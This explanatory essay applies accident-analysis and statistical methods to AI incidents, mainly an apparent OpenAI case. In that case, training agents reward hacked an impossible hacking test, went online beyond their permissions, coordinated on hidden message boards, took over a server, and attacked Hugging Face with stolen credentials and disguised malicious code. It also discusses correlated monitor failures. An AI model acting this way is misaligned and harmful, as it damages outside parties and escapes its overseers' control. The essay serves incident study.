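Given the account, the students rated whichever outcome they believed had happened as 15 to 23 percentage points more likely. The figures in the last column add up to 170 percent, so the students can't all have been picking up real clues. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave it too high a probability.

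The participants were students reading brief texts, and a professional with full logs may do better or worse. But Cook, who calls hindsight bias the main obstacle to accident investigation, expects it to affect every kind of judgement about past events. Hindsight bias makes a warning look much clearer to the investigator than it did to the person who received it, and the investigator then names "they ignored the warning" as the root cause.

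OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that, a month before the alert of June 27, an internal team had seen an agent using the improvised message board and agents going online without permission. OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

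Whether the staff should have acted on June 27 depends on what such alerts usually meant. If the same tool had raised hundreds of false alarms, letting the run continue was a more reasonable decision than it looks now. OpenAI could test this with experienced responders who don't know which alert came before the break-in. It would show them that alert as it appeared that day, mixed with old alerts that proved harmless, and ask which runs they would stop.

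Hindsight bias is a weaker excuse for what came later. On July 5, after the Artifactory server failed, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They treated this as a security incident at the time, so its seriousness was clear without hindsight. OpenAI says the significance of the message board still wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Its cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

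### Repairing the method

Some defenders of root-cause analysis accept most of these complaints and want to improve the method. Patient Safety Solutions' *Trolling the RCA* (2017), a reply to Peerally and other critics, insists that the method isn't dead. In 2015 the National Patient Safety Foundation, an American non-profit, had issued guidance called RCA2 ("RCA squared"), where the 2 marks a second A, for "actions".

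RCA2 recommends that hospitals choose which incidents to investigate by how much harm they could cause and how likely they are to recur, so that a near miss can get as much attention as an injury. It requires investigators to look for the cause behind any human error or broken rule. It also ranks remedies by strength. The strongest are physical changes and devices that make an error impossible, and the weakest are training, new policies, warnings and double checks. Most of the hospital's response to the first wrong lens was of the weakest kind. In the shop, a live database that rejects the agent's password is a strong remedy, while an extra line in the prompt asking the agent to be careful is a weak one.

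The engineer Nancy Leveson wants to replace the chain of events altogether as a way of explaining accidents. Card quotes her description of the five whys as "perhaps the most simplistic" technique for analysing accidents. Leveson argues that the analyst largely chooses where a chain starts and what goes into it, and that a chain of failures can't easily describe an accident in which every part worked. In the shop's case, the password was valid, the database deleted what it was told to delete, and the agent completed a task, but the way these parts interacted caused the trouble.

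Leveson's method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), treats safety as a problem of control. Investigators first define the loss and the limits the system should have kept to, such as "the agent never changes live data". They then draw a diagram of who or what controls whom, with instructions going down and information coming back up. For each controller, they ask why its actions made sense given the information it had. Finally, they look for faults in the control structure as a whole.

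In the shop, the controllers include the agent, the engineer, the managers and the company that trained the model. The engineer didn't know that the agent would look for a substitute. The managers' nightly report showed how many records the agent had deleted but not which database it had used. The model's developer may not have known that customers run such agents without a confirmation step. This analysis includes both investigators' causes and one that neither identified, the missing information in the nightly report.

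CAST takes more time and skill, and it still depends on judgement. The investigator has to decide whether to include the model's developer in the diagram, and an investigator who works for the shop may leave the developer out.

Critics and defenders of root causes can agree that a cause may be worth fixing even if it isn't the only one. The engineer can separate the passwords without first proving the training specialist wrong. The dispute matters when a team has money for only one repair, or when it claims to have ended a whole class of accidents by fixing "the" root cause.

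### Near misses on the railway

In 1931, the American insurance expert H. W. Heinrich claimed that minor and serious incidents in factories have the same causes. Safety researchers call this the common cause hypothesis. If it is true, investigators can learn much more about serious incidents by studying minor ones, which are far more common. The hypothesis is about whole classes of incident. Near misses as a group might have the same mix of causes as accidents even if no two incidents shared a cause.

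*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) tested it on 240 incidents involving train drivers at one British company. Of these, 17 involved a death or injury, 25 involved only damage, and 198 were near misses. Wright read each report, drew a causal tree and assigned codes from a list of 21, which covered technical faults, drivers' errors, training and maintenance, and wider matters such as procedures and culture. Codes were assigned 750 times in total. In a check on 14 incidents, two coders agreed on 29 codes and disagreed on 8. Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf published the results in 2004.

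The deadly and injurious incidents had 4.6 codes each on average and the near misses 2.9. That doesn't show that serious accidents have more causes, because panels of senior managers had investigated all the deaths and injuries in depth, and a longer investigation finds more. So Wright compared shares. If training made up a certain percentage of the codes for accidents, the hypothesis predicted about the same percentage for near misses. For 18 of the 21 codes the differences weren't statistically significant. Three codes did differ:

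| Code | Share of codes, deaths and injuries | Share of codes, near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based errors (faulty reasoning in an unfamiliar situation) | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| Training | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Procedures | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Wright calls this qualified support for the hypothesis. Even the three exceptions may come from how people investigated. Managers, who traditionally think of training and procedures, ran the inquiries into deaths and injuries. More than half of the near misses came from drivers' own confidential reports, and people are poor at noticing their own knowledge-based errors. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel describe something similar. Here the 21 codes were the same for everyone, but uniform codes can't correct for questions the original investigators never asked.

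The support is also weaker than "18 of 21" suggests. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that two groups are the same, especially when one has only 17 incidents. Wright set a strict threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. This is good practice when looking for differences, but the hypothesis here predicts none, so a stricter threshold makes it easier to pass. At the usual 5 percent threshold, two of the four broad groups of codes would also have differed. The calculation also treats all the codes as independent, although several often come from one incident.

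*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) later found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses on Dutch railways where trains had passed a signal at danger. Neither result shows that the causes combine in the same way in both. If Cook is right, the combination matters most, and it could differ between two groups of incidents that have identical shares of every code. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) accordingly states the common cause hypothesis in terms of networks of factors.

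### OpenAI's two descriptions of its incident

OpenAI had near misses of its own before July. On May 8, an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that needed files it couldn't reach. It tried to make the Artifactory server fetch them from the internet, and failed. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file of protein data left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the server. None of these agents was taking a hacking test, but in the first two cases the agent couldn't complete its task as intended and looked for a way around the obstacle.

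In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes the Hugging Face incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The three it lists are impossible tasks in ExploitGym (the hacking test the agents were taking), models that persist for a long time, and messages that led other agents away from their goal. A few paragraphs later, OpenAI says the agents were reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend, and that reward hacking exists in all current frontier language models. So OpenAI describes the incident both as rare and as an example of something common to all these models.

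The two descriptions are compatible because they answer different questions, which in Woodward's terms compare the incident with different alternatives. One question is why the break-in happened in these runs and not in the many others. Reward hacking can't explain that if every model does it, just as oxygen can't explain why one house on a street burned down. The other question is what would have happened with a model that didn't look for shortcuts. Even if it had met the same impossible tasks, persisted for as long and read the same messages, such a model probably wouldn't have targeted Hugging Face to get the answers.

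A rare event can easily depend on a condition that is common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every model has the tendency, 1 run in 10 has an impossible task, 1 in 100 lasts long enough and 1 in 100 has messages from other agents. If these conditions are independent, only 1 run in 100,000 meets all four. OpenAI's conditions weren't independent. Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were impossible, and agents that worked for longer were more likely to join the discussion. When conditions make each other more likely, they occur together more often than this multiplication suggests. The combination may therefore be rare across everything OpenAI's models do, yet quite likely whenever persistent agents take a test with unsolvable tasks and a server they can write to.

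The list of conditions also depends on who is investigating. OpenAI gives its three conditions in a chapter on alignment. Its chapter on security lists unexpected coordination between agents, unknown flaws in supporting software, and indirect routes through the network. Only communication between agents appears on both lists. Both can be correct, but someone who read only the alignment chapter would compare this incident with those at other companies differently from someone who read only the security chapter.

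The descriptions also lead to different remedies. If the confluence is the problem, OpenAI can break it by removing unsolvable tasks from the test or closing the channel between agents. If the problem is reward hacking, it has to change how it trains its models, and other companies probably have to do the same. The choice depends on how many other confluences are waiting. Suppose there are 100 different ones, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a serious incident in a given year:

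| Remedy | Chance of at least one serious incident in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.99^100 = 63.4% |
| Rule out one confluence completely | 1 − 0.99^99 = 63.0% |
| Halve the chance of an incident in every confluence | 1 − 0.995^100 = 39.4% |

When 100 different confluences of factors can cause an accident, perfectly repairing one of them hardly helps, while even a mediocre repair of what they have in common helps a great deal. When there is only one confluence, the perfect repair is better because it removes the whole danger.

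OpenAI's experience in July suggests that the incident had more than one cause. After the server failed, staff blocked the flaw that had given agents control of it and took the shared password away from new runs. Tests resumed on July 7, and on July 8 agents were online again through the same server. They then exploited a separate flaw that nobody had known about. Cook would expect this result from fixing only the last in a chain of causes.

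A general remedy doesn't have to be a change in training. OpenAI later removed the server from its research test environment, and its new design puts independent barriers around any code that might be dangerous, on the assumption that some of them will fail. Such barriers work against many confluences, including those that have nothing to do with reward hacking. OpenAI's plan combines them with new alignment training, so the company can act before settling which description is better. Other developers still have to work out which factors apply to them, because an impossible task in ExploitGym is a problem only for those who run that test, while a model that looks for shortcuts could cause trouble in almost any of their tests.

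## Weighing one cause against several

Developers who want to know whether the factors behind OpenAI's incident also apply to them usually have little evidence beyond what the published incidents have in common. A shared feature is weaker evidence of a common cause if it would also appear often in incidents with separate causes.

### Correlation and screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the link between correlation and common causes in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, three years after his death. Two events A and B are positively correlated if they occur together more often than they would by chance:

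P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, there are then three possibilities: A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. In the last case C makes each of them more likely, and it also "screens off" A from B. This means that for someone who already knows whether C happened, learning about A gives no further information about B:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C), and likewise when C is absent.

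The mercury in a barometer often falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. If the pressure drops but the barometer is broken and the mercury stays where it is, a storm is just as likely.

Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), the restaurant's food is bad on 10 percent of nights. Each actor then has an 80 percent chance of falling ill, compared with 10 percent on other nights, so each is ill on 17 percent of nights overall. Both are ill on 7.3 percent of nights, compared with the 2.9 percent expected if their illnesses were unrelated. The correlation disappears within the nights with bad food and within the other nights.

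On a night when both actors are ill, the probability that the food was bad is 0.064 / 0.073, or 88 percent. On the other 12 percent of such nights, they fell ill for separate reasons. So a correlation over many nights is good evidence that bad food sometimes makes both actors ill, but it doesn't prove that it did so on any particular night. People who ask whether two AI incidents share a cause are usually asking about a single pair of incidents, which corresponds to one night, and they rarely have records of many similar pairs.

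Resemblance between incidents is different from correlation. The Latin and Armenian words for "two", "duo" and "erku", sound nothing alike, but they are evidence that the languages have a common ancestor because Latin "du" regularly corresponds to Armenian "erk". Two agents that both write "this is a simulation" before an attack resemble each other, but to find a correlation, an investigator would have to count how often agents write this when they attack and how often they write it when they don't.

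The philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the past few centuries, so years with high water also tend to have expensive bread. Neither causes the other, and there's no reason to think they have a common cause. Defenders of the principle reply that the yearly figures aren't independent samples, since each year's sea level is close to the last one's. They conclude that the pattern isn't a correlation in Reichenbach's sense. But this reply may exclude too much. An actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow, so the illnesses in the theatre troupe might not count as a correlation either.

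Monthly counts of AI incidents have the same problem, since two developers' totals would rise together if both ran more tests every month. Comparing incidents per run, or changes from one month to the next, removes much of this effect.

Screening off is also an imperfect test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, some common causes don't screen off their effects, and some things that screen off two events aren't common causes. If one agent leaves a message and a second agent acts on it, the message screens off the second agent's behaviour from the first's, just as a faulty test environment they shared would. An investigator can't distinguish spread from a shared environment by the correlations alone, and needs to know which agent acted first and what each one read.

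When effects share two causes, they remain somewhat correlated even after investigators account for one cause. So if agents from two companies still tended to misbehave in the same exercises when every connection was open, investigators would have reason to look for a second shared cause, perhaps in the exercises or in how the companies train their models.

### How much a matching detail is worth

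The calculation for the two sick actors uses Bayes's rule, which combines the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence (the prior) with how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence, to give its probability afterwards (the posterior). For two incidents that match in some detail,

P(shared | match) = P(match | shared) × P(shared) / [P(match | shared) × P(shared) + P(match | separate) × P(separate)].

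Suppose an investigator gives two break-ins a 10 percent prior probability of having a shared cause, and that such a cause would make them match in a certain detail 80 percent of the time. The detail is that the agent ignored a warning, and half of all incidents have it. Two incidents with separate causes would then both have it 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of the time, and the posterior is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.26.

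The match has raised the probability of a shared cause from 10 to 26 percent, so separate causes are still much more likely. Suppose instead that in both incidents the agent attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target, and that this happens in only 5 percent of incidents. Two unrelated incidents would both have this detail only 0.25 percent of the time, so the match would raise the probability of a shared cause from 10 to 97 percent.

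The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Here the ratio is 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2 for the common detail and 0.8 / 0.0025 = 320 for the rare one.

These figures assume that the investigator chose the detail before looking. If the investigator instead compared the two incidents on 50 unrelated details, each present in 5 percent of incidents, the chance of at least one coincidental match would be 1 − 0.9975^50, or 11.8 percent. Even if a shared cause were certain to produce a match somewhere, the posterior would be at most

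0.1 / (0.1 + 0.118 × 0.9) = 0.49.

This is the Texas sharpshooter's error again, applied to the details of incidents. It's easy to make with AI incidents because a transcript contains many details, including the programming language, the time of day and the wording of the prompt, and few people record the ones they compared and found different.

The prior matters too, and nobody has measured how often pairs of AI incidents have a shared cause. It is therefore worth repeating the calculation with several priors:

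| Matching detail | Prior 1% | Prior 10% | Prior 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present in half of incidents | 3% | 26% | 58% |
| Present in 5% of incidents, named in advance | 76% | 97% | 99% |
| Present in 5% of incidents, picked from 50 afterwards | At most 8% | At most 49% | At most 78% |

People who start with very different priors all end up thinking a shared cause is likely when the evidence is a rare detail named in advance, but they still disagree when it is either of the other two kinds of detail.

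A detail can also be so rare that it remains strong evidence even when someone notices it afterwards. For example, in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts, a real website shared its name with a fictional target. An investigator could compare unrelated tests on thousands of details and hardly ever find such a coincidence, so it is strong evidence that the two companies used the same or closely related exercises. It is much weaker evidence of why their models attacked the site.

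The way people find incidents can also weaken the evidence from a match. Suppose one company reports an incident with the 5 percent detail, and another company then searches its own records for that detail and finds an incident that has it. Any incident found this way was certain to match. If the search would have found one whether or not there was a shared cause, only the first incident's detail counts as evidence, and the posterior falls from 97 percent to below 70 percent.

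Fitting one more incident is weak evidence for a hypothesis that fits almost every incident. If the proposed shared cause is that "the agent kept pursuing its task", and 95 percent of incidents have that feature, finding it in both incidents raises the probability of a shared cause only from 10 to 11 percent. The hypothesis that predicted the rare website detail, by contrast, could easily have failed. If the two incidents had not matched on that detail, its probability would have dropped from 10 to about 2 percent.

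### Agents that influence each other

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of many incidents is valid only if the incidents are independent, apart from any effect of the cause in question. Otherwise the calculation counts the same evidence several times.

The break-in at Hugging Face is an extreme case. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the records. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and about 700 in the attack. These agents were reading each other's messages, so the 700 are weaker evidence of a strong tendency in the model than they would be if each had decided alone to attack Hugging Face, when the evidence would be overwhelming.

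The timing shows the effect of those messages. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. About 20 percent were taking part when one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and participation rose above 90 percent within hours. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but went ahead, writing "task impossible, peers doing it".

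Statisticians have a formula for how many independent observations a correlated group is worth. If there are n agents and the correlation between any two agents' decisions is ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nobody has measured the correlation ρ for these agents. If ρ were only 0.1, the 700 agents would count as about ten independent observations, and adding thousands more to the same board would never raise that above ten. If ρ were 0.5, the 700 would count as two.

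The right number also depends on the question. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal research model, so an OpenAI engineer who wants to know how that model behaves when it finds such a board can learn a lot from hundreds of decisions. But for someone asking whether OpenAI's incident has the same cause as Anthropic's, the whole attack counts as one incident.

Agents can also be wrong about whether they are acting independently. One agent started the main message board, and others found its message and copied the technique. When the first agent saw their replies, it apparently concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, without realising how much it had inspired them. A human who saw only the replies could easily make the same mistake and infer that the model has a strong tendency to invent message boards.

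To find the independent cases, investigators have to trace which agents saw what. Wijk and colleagues did this for the personal mailboxes that agents set up on the board. One agent created a mailbox on the evening of July 9, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent, which seems not to have known about the first, had the same idea because the board had become too crowded. The earliest clear case of copying they found came about eight hours after that, when an agent inspected another agent's new mailbox and made its own seven minutes after that mailbox appeared. The two inventions are evidence about what the model tends to do when a board gets crowded, while the later mailboxes mostly show that agents copy a useful idea.

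Another group of agents had started a separate board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder didn't know about it. So the evidence that these agents tend to look for ways to communicate comes almost entirely from a few separate inventions, including those during training in May, rather than from the 1,200 participants.

### Common-cause failures in engineering

Engineers have to account for dependence between failures whenever they install a backup. A power station with two cooling pumps is much safer than one with a single pump, but only if the pumps rarely fail together.

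A common-cause failure requires a cause that makes a component fail and a coupling factor that exposes several components to it. If two electrical relays fail because they are in the same damp room, the damp is the cause and the shared room is the coupling factor. An engineer can dry the room or move one of the relays. With Irregular's tests, fixing the configuration removes the cause. Spreading the tests over several suppliers wouldn't prevent configuration mistakes, but each mistake would affect fewer companies.

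The simplest way to put numbers on this is the beta-factor model, which appears in a handbook that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has for assessing events at power plants. If each component fails with probability Q, the model assumes that a fraction β of those failures strike every component in the group at once and that the rest are independent. For two components,

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

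Suppose a developer has two monitors that each miss 1 percent of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, both miss the same action 0.01 percent of the time. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the formula gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.11 percent, which is 11 times as often. Adding a third monitor then hardly helps:

| Number of monitors | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
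|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

A developer with two such monitors would do better to make them less alike than to add a third. For instance, if the first monitor reads only an agent's reasoning, a second that reads the agent's actions is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. Halving the shared fraction to 5 percent would cut the joint failure rate from 0.11 to 0.06 percent.

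Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem in their own investigation. They had far too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not clearly identify this as malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the action. The second check by a similar system didn't help much here, though one case can't show how often this happens.

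Under the beta-factor model, if one of the two monitors has just missed something, the chance that the other missed it too is about 11 percent, compared with 1 percent if they failed independently. For the same reason, an incident at one company should prompt others with the same supplier to check their own tests, even if such incidents are rare overall.

The model's main weakness is that it allows only for failures of one monitor or of all, while a shared cause might disable two out of three. NRC says American plant operators have typically replaced it with more detailed models, although it remains useful when data are scarce. NRC uses the alpha-factor model, which is based on the share of failure events that involved exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. Suppose 90 percent of failure events involve one monitor out of three, 7 percent involve two and 3 percent involve all three.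 With the same 1 percent failure rate for each monitor, NRC's formula gives about a 0.03 percent chance that all three fail, a third of the beta-factor estimate.

To use the better model, a developer would need records of how many monitors failed in each event, including partial failures that did no harm. Neither model can identify a cause. If β is high, the developer knows that something connects the monitors but still has to find out what it is.

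### Acting before the cause is certain

People often have to decide what to do while a shared cause is still only a possibility. Let p be the probability that there is one, C the cost of acting if there isn't, and L the loss from failing to act if there is. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and waiting has an expected cost of pL. Acting is therefore better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

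p > C / (C + L).

If a needless pause in testing would cost a company $1 million and failing to make a needed one would cost it $19 million, the company should pause once the probability of a shared cause exceeds 5 percent. The 26 percent probability based on the common detail would justify a pause, even though separate causes would still be more likely.

Each action has its own threshold, so one hypothesis can justify some measures and not others. Checking whether a test network is closed takes little effort, and a developer should do it on the slightest suspicion. Retraining a model is expensive and may introduce new problems, so it requires much stronger evidence. L should include only the loss that the action would prevent. If a pause would prevent only half of the expected damage, the company should halve L, which in this example raises the threshold to about 10 percent.

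Aviation regulators faced such a decision in March 2019. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX had crashed about 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The two planes shared a fairly new design, and both crashed soon after takeoff. These similarities were a good reason to look for a shared cause, but they were quite general. Takeoff and the climb that follows are among the riskier parts of any flight, so two unrelated crashes could easily both happen then.

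Officials and engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) disagreed about whether to ground the Boeing 737 Max. Wallace reports in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation* that engineers who oversaw Boeing recommended grounding the plane during the investigation because they saw similarities between the crashes. Other data suggested that the crashes did not involve the same system. Shepardson of Reuters writes that an FAA engineer drafted a risk analysis on March 12 that put the risk at over 13 times the agency's guideline, and that an official took this to mean a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days.

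About 40 countries had already barred the plane when Canada did the same on March 13. Canada cited what WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* describes as "possible but unproven similarities" in satellite tracking data. The FAA had maintained that it had no data showing the jets were unsafe, but it grounded them hours after Canada did.

By then the FAA had more specific evidence. In its emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), it cited new information from the wreckage about how the Ethiopian plane was configured just after takeoff, and refined satellite data on its flight path. Together these showed similarities that warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". The FAA didn't claim in the order to have found the cause.

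The similarity was also less open to the sharpshooter objection than one noticed only after a second crash, because it pointed to a mechanism the FAA already suspected. In December 2018, before the second crash, the FAA had estimated that a design flaw in MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't correct it, according to FlightGlobal. That estimate assumed a fleet of 4,800 planes, whereas fewer than 400 were flying in March 2019.

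The decision rule shows why proof wasn't necessary. Suppose another crash would be 40 times as harmful as a needless 60-day grounding. If the shared cause was real, and the chance of a crash within 60 days was 25 percent, the expected harm from not acting would be 0.25 × 40, or ten times the harm of the grounding. Grounding is then justified if the probability of a shared cause is above 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9 percent. The ratio of 40 is invented, but even a ratio of 12 would put the threshold at only 25 percent.

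Accounts differ on whether the FAA waited too long. Wallace writes that headquarters overrode its engineers, while AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* presents the delay as an effort to get and interpret better data. If a 25 percent risk over 60 days is spread evenly, the risk was about 0.5 percent per day, or about 1.4 percent over the three days between the second crash and the grounding. The true figure was probably lower because so many countries had already stopped the flights. Waiting for data is worth this risk only if the data could change the decision. If the probability of a shared cause was already so far above the threshold that no likely finding would have brought it below, the FAA gained nothing by waiting.

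Investigators later established that the two crashes shared a cause. In both, MCAS had automatically pushed the plane's nose down in response to faulty readings from a sensor, as PBS's *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix* describes. The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and pilot training. But grounding the plane on March 13 would have been reasonable even if the crashes had turned out to be unrelated.

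## Comparing cases with and without the suspected cause

AI developers often have records of thousands of runs, most of them uneventful, so they can compare how often incidents happen with and without the suspected cause. After two aircraft crashes, investigators have to work from wreckage and flight data. Pausing a test, like grounding an aircraft, gives investigators time to find out whether the suspected cause is real.

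### Why a study of failures isn't enough

In 1950 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a study that compared 649 men in hospital with lung cancer to 649 male patients with other diseases. Of the cancer patients, 99.7 percent had smoked, but so had 96 percent of the others. Anyone who studied only the cancer patients would not have known that smoking was almost as common among the other patients. The evidence against smoking was the difference in the number of non-smokers, 2 among the cancer patients and 27 among the others.

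The same caution applies to the fact that all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests it ran with one outside partner. If that partner had built 95 percent of the tests in which such an incident was possible, all four would come from its tests 81 percent of the time by chance alone. If it had built 10 percent of them, the chance would be 1 in 10,000. The case against the partner's environment is strong regardless of the count, because Anthropic found the open connection.

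Epidemiologists make the comparison in two ways. A cohort study takes people who were exposed to the suspected cause and people who weren't, and compares how often the outcome follows in each group. A case-control study takes people who already have the outcome (the cases) and similar people who don't (the controls), and compares how common exposure was in each group.

Suppose a developer has records of 100,000 runs and suspects that unsolvable tasks lead agents to break out of their tests. The numbers in this example are invented.

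| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable task | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |
| Solvable task | 36 | 89,964 | 90,000 |

In a cohort study, the developer compares 40 incidents in 10,000 runs with the condition to 36 in 90,000 runs without it, or 0.4 percent to 0.04 percent. The rate ratio is 10, meaning the incident occurs 10 times as often with the condition as without it. But to calculate these rates, the developer has to check whether the task was solvable in each of the 100,000 runs, which may take an expert an hour per run.

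In a case-control study, the developer checks the tasks in the 76 incidents and in a random sample of uneventful runs, say four for each incident, or 304. About 30 of those would have had an unsolvable task and 274 a solvable one. The odds ratio is then

(40 × 274) / (36 × 30) = 10.1,

almost the same answer from 380 runs. By the same formula, Doll and Hill's figures give an odds ratio of 14 for smoking. The shortcut works because incidents are rare. If half the runs with unsolvable tasks and 5 percent of the others had ended in an incident, the rate ratio would still be 10 but the odds ratio would be 19. A case-control study also can't show how common incidents are, because the investigator decides how many controls to include.

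Most of the difficulty is in choosing the controls, which have to be runs that could have become incidents. If the developer took them from ordinary customer chats, nearly any feature of a cybersecurity test would look like a cause of break-ins. The investigators also have to examine both groups equally closely. A team that spends a week on each incident and five minutes on each control will find more broken tasks among the incidents, even if broken tasks are no more common there.

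### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a much less serious problem to its source. Several of the company's models had begun using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI had counted these two words because a safety researcher had already noticed them, so this result was open to the sharpshooter objection. The larger rise that came with GPT-5.4 was better evidence because the company already knew which words to count.

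With GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the creatures were concentrated in responses to people who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". Its prompt asked the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so the rate ratio is

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 78.

OpenAI took this as evidence against a general fashion on the internet, which would have affected all the personalities more evenly. It did not rule out several other explanations. The prompt itself might have produced the goblins. People who choose a nerdy personality might also ask more questions about fantasy games. Their taste would then be a confounder, which is something that affects both the suspected cause and the outcome and so can create a link between them. The way OpenAI had trained the model might also be the cause.

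OpenAI checked the reward signals it used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

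The comparison was between answers to the same task, so the result can't be explained by Nerdy training having more tasks about fantasy. It is also unlikely to be chance. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that can give 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 in favour of the creatures. If the creatures had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, 16 or more out of 21 would come up about 1 time in 75, and with more datasets the result would be rarer still. The outputs with goblins may well have scored higher because they were funnier, but training on those scores would still reinforce the goblins along with the jokes.

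This still didn't explain why goblins also appeared in responses without the Nerdy prompt. So OpenAI tracked goblin mentions in responses with and without the prompt during training, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both. That rules out any explanation confined to the prompt or to the people who selected it. OpenAI's explanation is that the habit spread through later training. Developers often train a model further on its own outputs, so a phrase that scores highly under one personality can end up in the training examples for all of them.

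The parallel rise is the weakest part of the argument, since any other change in the same training could have raised both lines. A firmer test would be to train two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare how often each mentions goblins. OpenAI doesn't report such a test, probably because it would be expensive.

In its one intervention, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. If users' interests had been the main cause, the mentions would have continued at the same rate after those users switched to other personalities.

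GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. This is still consistent with the theory, because retiring the personality removed a prompt from the product but did not change GPT-5.5's training. That training had started before OpenAI identified the reward, and the model's fine-tuning examples contained many goblins and gremlins.

The rise shows that goblins can appear without the Nerdy prompt. It is consistent with the reward being the original cause but doesn't confirm it, because a new, unrelated source of goblins would have had the same effect. The theory does make a prediction about later models that could turn out to be wrong. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, so a model whose training began after both changes should rarely mention goblins. If it still mentions them often, OpenAI has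 missed something. A drop in goblins wouldn't show which of the two changes was responsible, but that hardly matters in practice.

### Unsolvable tasks at OpenAI

The evidence on the Hugging Face incident allows a similar comparison. The hacking test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them despite many attempts. Those 198 are 22 percent of the test, but they made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The rate ratio is

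(93 / 22) / (7 / 78) = 47.

Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93 percent came from a set of 198 that no model had solved, so the board covered at most about 214 tasks. That means agents discussed at most about 2 percent of the 700 tasks that some model had solved. It is very unlikely that the 198 tasks went unsolved because agents were busy on the board, since no model had solved them in any other setting either. Some of the 198 may be extremely hard rather than impossible, in which case the suspected cause is difficulty.

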